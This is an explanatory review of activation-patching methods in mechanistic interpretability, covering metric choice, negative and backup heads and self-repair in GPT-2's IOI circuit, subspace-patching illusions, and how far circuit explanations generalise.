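Two heads in the IOI circuit, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), lower the score of the correct name and are called Negative Name Movers. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by replacing words, they detected both heads using logit difference but only 10.7 using probability.

They denoised head 11.10 and measured how much the probability of the original answer changed. The corrupted prompt had already reduced that probability to 0.03, so it could fall by at most 0.03. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was two standard deviations below the average effect across all heads, or 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. To reach it, denoising 11.10 would have had to cut the probability by 90%, from 0.03 to 0.003. The actual effect was −0.022, which missed the threshold even though it cut the probability by about 73%, to 0.008.

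A logit has no lower bound, so the logit difference can still fall when a harmful head is patched in. Probability had more room to fall when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the run with noise, because the right name still had a probability of 0.13, and they could detect both heads using probability. When they instead replaced all three names with random ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and they could detect both heads with the logit difference but not with probability.

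KL divergence doesn't reliably solve this problem. It found both harmful heads when the corruption changed the second "John", but missed both when the corruption changed the names in the first clause. The logit difference found them in both cases.

Harmful heads also make it hard to judge a whole circuit, because a circuit that leaves them out may perform better than the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda called this an unsolved problem in 2024. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) deal with it by giving two scores, both of which compare the circuit's logit difference with the full model's at many circuit sizes. The first rewards high performance, and the second penalises any difference from the full model. A circuit that reaches 1.2 times the model's logit difference does well on the first score, but the second counts the extra 0.2 as an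 error. Mueller and colleagues chose the logit difference because of Zhang and Nanda's results, though they concede that no metric is perfect.

### Tests on newer models

Zhang and Nanda tested models with up to 6 billion parameters and used only denoising. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) patched in both directions on Gaperon-8B, a slightly larger model that its developers had trained to switch from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. The paper's default corruption replaced the phrase's embeddings with noise. In six of ten test cases, the model then produced junk such as repeated characters or HTML tags instead of English.

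They therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the phrase. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, restoring the clean state at the last position recovered 1% of the French preference under noise and 47% with ordinary words. Kulumba and colleagues think later heads still read from the corrupted positions, and that noise there stops them from working properly. The layer 3 figures contradict their statement elsewhere that noise inflates recovery in the early layers. Noise distorted the strength of the effects, but the overall circuit looked the same with either method.

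The replacement is harder to construct for models that handle images as well as text. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) uses pairs of related images instead of noise. *Where To Look?* (2026) compares two ways of degrading an image, blur and diffusion noise, on models including Qwen-2.5 and DeepSeek-VL. Its main result, a weak correlation between causal and spatial measures, held for most models under both methods. This comparison does not test Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, because neither method swaps in a different meaningful image.

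Researchers have not settled on a standard procedure. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices involved in removing parts of a model, and no two of the published studies it compares make all six in the same way. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat the strength of the noise as part of the question being asked, because a component's measured importance depends on the corrupted input as well as on the model. They found that small changes in the data or settings could produce very different circuits in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B.

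KL divergence also has numerical problems. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports infinite values for Pythia-160M, because the computer rounded some tiny probabilities to zero. The remaining KL results led to the same conclusions as the paper's other metrics. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, found a more widespread fault in PyTorch, the software library that many researchers use to run these models. When two distributions are almost identical, PyTorch's KL functions subtract nearly equal numbers, and the rounding errors can exceed the true value. The errors affected between 19% and 59% of the scores for connections in GPT-2 circuits. Weak connections are probably the most affected, since patching them barely changes the output. Yang and colleagues have released corrected code that removes almost all the errors.

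## What can a patching result miss, and how far does it generalise?

Noising a component that matters may have no visible effect if another component can do the same job. Nanda distinguishes two forms of this redundancy. In parallel redundancy, several heads or neurons compute the same thing without reading each other's outputs, so damage to one leaves the others unchanged. In serial redundancy, a later head does nothing relevant until an earlier head fails, then does that head's job.

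Nanda finds parallel redundancy easy to reason about. It behaves like an OR gate, and a researcher can expose it by patching the whole group together. Serial redundancy is harder. If the researcher noises the earlier head, the later one may compensate, so the score barely changes. Denoising can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the earlier head may trigger the later one, and the researcher then attributes the later head's effect to the patch.

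The IOI circuit contains eight "backup name movers", which compensate when the three main name movers fail. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads from GPT-2 Small, and the logit difference fell by only 0.28 from 2.57. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Nanda says he doesn't really know what to do about this. He points to causal scrubbing, which involves searching for the full set of components whose replacement destroys the behaviour.

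One of Nanda's two guesses about why models learn backups is dropout, a training technique that randomly sets parts of the network to zero. If each attention weight has a 10% chance of being set to zero, it is risky to rely on a single head for an important connection. Nanda believes GPT-2 was trained with dropout, though he notes that the documentation is poor. Most newer models are trained without it, and in 2023 he had only anecdotal evidence that they still had some redundancy.

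His other guess, which he calls wild, is superposition, where a model stores more features than it has neurons by having each neuron help represent several of them. Two features that share neurons interfere when both are present, so a backup might be worth having.

### How much do models repair?

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the head adds to the right answer's logit with everything after it held fixed. The total effect also includes the response of later components. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3.

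A month after Nanda's post, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. They say that finding self-repair without dropout disproves the suggestion by Wang and colleagues that dropout causes backup behaviour. The result shows that dropout isn't necessary for backup behaviour, but dropout could still make it stronger in GPT-2.

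Heimersheim and Nanda cite the 70% figure when they discuss backup heads, and they argue that the remaining 30% is usually enough to detect the original head. The figure is accurate, but it comes from removing whole attention layers, and it combines two processes. A later attention layer does more, and later MLP layers do less erasure, which is McGrath and colleagues' term for partly cancelling what earlier layers wrote. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The usual measure counts that 0.7 as repair, although nothing has taken over the head's job.

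Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied so much that they reject any rule such as "late heads are repaired by 70%". When the same head was removed, later components might do almost nothing on one token and overcompensate on another, making the prediction better than it was with the head intact.

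Part of the repair came from LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model converts it to logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including the right answer's logit. Rushing and Nanda put this contribution at around 30%. They sometimes describe that as a share of the self-repair and sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect, but they measured it as a share of the direct effect. They warn that the figure is rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

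Nanda is not very worried about self-repair when finding circuits. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they should still rank near the top even if patching greatly underestimates their importance. Heads near the cutoff are more likely to be misranked, because the amount of self-repair varies from head to head.

### Do backup heads switch on?

The negative heads in IOI account for some of the apparent backup behaviour. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) removed the three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution changed. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the repair. They suppress a name that earlier heads are promoting, so they suppress it less once the name movers are gone. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when the copying stops.

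In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair in general works more like the negative heads. They changed the signal from the two layer 9 name movers in steps, from its normal value to its value on a prompt with the names swapped, instead of deleting the heads. If a later head were a backup that switches on, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit instead helped more as the signal weakened, in a roughly straight line. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, seven times the next largest. On this view, the opposing response is already present in the intact model and is not switched on by deletion.

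The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch in those seven heads. The evidence is weaker for the whole circuit, because two of the backup heads barely responded and head 11.10 followed a curve. That curve became a straight line when Ahmad and colleagues also fixed the output of head 10.7, which had been absorbing much of the change. They accept that components elsewhere may switch on suddenly.

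Whichever account is right, measuring a single head in the intact model is a poor way to find backups. Gong and colleagues tested how well existing scores separated the eight backups from the other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best existing score reached 0.665. They then measured each head's effect with and without the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew when the name movers were missing. This ranking reached 0.941. It fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other trios of heads whose loss did similar damage, so the growth depended on which heads were missing. The method requires the researcher to know the main heads already.

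Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for what the single-head scores leave out. The effect from noising equals the effect from denoising plus an interaction term:

interaction = clean − (corrupted run, head restored) − (clean run, head corrupted) + corrupted

For one input of an OR gate, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Denoising that input gives an effect of 1, and adding the interaction gives the noising effect, which is 0. The IOI backup heads have negative interactions of this kind, so noising misses them. Ranking heads by denoising instead misses the heads that detect repeated names, which score near zero because they need other heads to be working too.

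How much noising and denoising disagree depends on the prompts. When the two IOI prompts differed only by swapping the names, the two methods ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it was as low as 0.15. Heads' individual scores also don't predict the effect of corrupting them as a group. Corrupting all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than corrupting only the 26 heads in the circuit did.

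### Patching part of an activation

Redundancy hides components that matter, but patching part of an activation can make an irrelevant component look important. In a subspace patch, the researcher copies only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction, hoping to find the direction that encodes a feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (ICLR 2024) that such a patch can change the output through a pathway that is dormant on both prompts.

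A two-number activation is enough to show the problem. The first number is 1 when the name is Mary and −1 when it is John. Later components read only the second number, which is 0 on both prompts. Copying the whole activation from the John run into the Mary run changes (1, 0) to (−1, 0). The output stays the same, which correctly shows that this activation doesn't affect the answer.

Suppose the researcher copies only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1). Both numbers fall by 1, giving (0, −1). The second number now has a value it had in neither run, so the output changes and the diagonal seems to carry the name. A search for the direction with the strongest effect would favour the diagonal, because no other direction moves the second number further.

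Patching the whole activation as well would expose the error in this example. Copying a complete head output avoids this problem, because every number then has a value from one of the two runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues contested the argument about illusions in a 2024 reply, and Ahmad and colleagues still list the argument as disputed.

### Specific and incomplete explanations

Even a sound patching result applies only to the kind of prompts that produced it. Nanda distinguishes explanations that are too specific, which cover a component's behaviour only on a narrow set of inputs, from incomplete ones, which leave out part of how the component does its task.

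Nanda's example of incomplete work is the research on induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "A" was followed by "B" earlier, an induction head promotes "B" when "A" comes up again. The original description left out fuzzier behaviour, such as checking whether several preceding tokens match, but the heads do continue repeated text in a wide range of settings. He criticises the IOI work for being too specific. The researchers studied the circuit on simple sentences of one type, and the same heads could be doing something quite different on other text.

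Patching tends to produce specific explanations because it relies on closely matched prompts and reveals only what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda refer readers to this part of Nanda's discussion for these limits.

Nanda nevertheless defends narrow work because it is much more tractable and can quickly narrow down the plausible hypotheses. Researchers who became very good at it might build debuggers for models, or isolate particular features such as goals or deception. He thinks the field has neglected general understanding, which researchers would need to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs or to guarantee that a system will never manipulate its user. He wants generality to be the eventual aim, but tells researchers not to reject an experiment just because its prompts are narrow.

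### What would count as general?

Nanda lists several kinds of evidence that an explanation holds beyond the prompts it was based on. He treats generality as a matter of degree and doesn't say how much evidence is enough to establish it.

| Evidence | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | the weights of two heads show that together they can continue any repeated text | the analysis usually ignores terms that look unimportant |
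| Testing on the full data distribution | comparing a supposed number neuron's activations on numbers and on everything else | a second role on 0.01% of inputs is easy to miss |
| Widening the distribution | testing induction heads on repeated random tokens | much weaker if random tokens were also used to find the heads |
| Agreement between independent methods | the texts that activate a neuron most match the results of patching it | the most activating texts can be very misleading alone |

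A researcher can strengthen the first kind by replacing a component with a hand-written version of what it supposedly does, then checking how much worse the model's predictions get. Redundancy can undermine this test too, because if the model predicts well without the component, even a bad replacement will seem to work.

Nanda's example is L1H4 (layer 1, head 4), an attention head in a small attention-only model that completes Python docstrings, the descriptions programmers write inside their code. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) found that L1H4 acted as an induction head in one part of the circuit for this task and as a previous-token head, which copies information from the token just before, in another. Further investigation suggested that the head really does have both roles.

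On a narrower set of prompts, L1H4 might have shown only the induction behaviour, and a researcher could reasonably have called it an induction head. The standard test on repeated random tokens would have exposed the mistake, because L1H4 does very badly on it. This is a good reason to use a second test that has little in common with the original prompts, since more docstrings of the same type might never have revealed the head's other role.

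### The IOI heads on other text

Nanda lists as an open problem how well the IOI circuit explains what the same heads do on arbitrary text. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, varied the original sentences slightly. The circuit is usually described as finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other. This algorithm should fail when the prompt repeats the right answer as well. One variant of the John and Mary prompt does this by adding that "Mary was happy" just before John gives someone a drink, and another mentions Mary three times.

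They generated 200 prompts of each type and compared the full model with the original 26-head circuit.

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain because of how it was tested. To run a circuit alone, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations. The original circuit has a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repeated names, but none from the later mentions of "Mary". The test therefore removed the information that Mary was also repeated, so the circuit suppressed only John.

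Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. Both circuits they found reused all 26 heads and the original 110 connections, and added connections from the extra mentions of Mary (10 in one circuit and 20 in the other). They recovered about 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. The list of heads generalised better than the explanation of what they compute, at least across sentences about two people and a gift.

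The line between the circuit's main and backup name movers is less clear in ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers sometimes copy names there even when the main ones are intact. "Backup" describes their role in IOI sentences, and they may simply be name movers that don't normally copy names in those sentences.

McDougall and colleagues come closest to the test Nanda wanted, though only for one head. They studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and argue that it suppresses copying. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers that token's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which helps the model predict "war". Lowering the score of the correct name in an IOI sentence is one case of this behaviour.

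"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" combines several of the kinds of evidence on Nanda's list. It calculates from the weights alone that, for 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. The paper also samples from the 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect, and 80% of the sample met its criteria for copy suppression.

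Finally, they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the damage with that from removing the head's direct effect on the output. Measured by KL divergence, copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of that effect across the text. The explanation doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly, and head 10.7 is only one of the 26 heads in the circuit.
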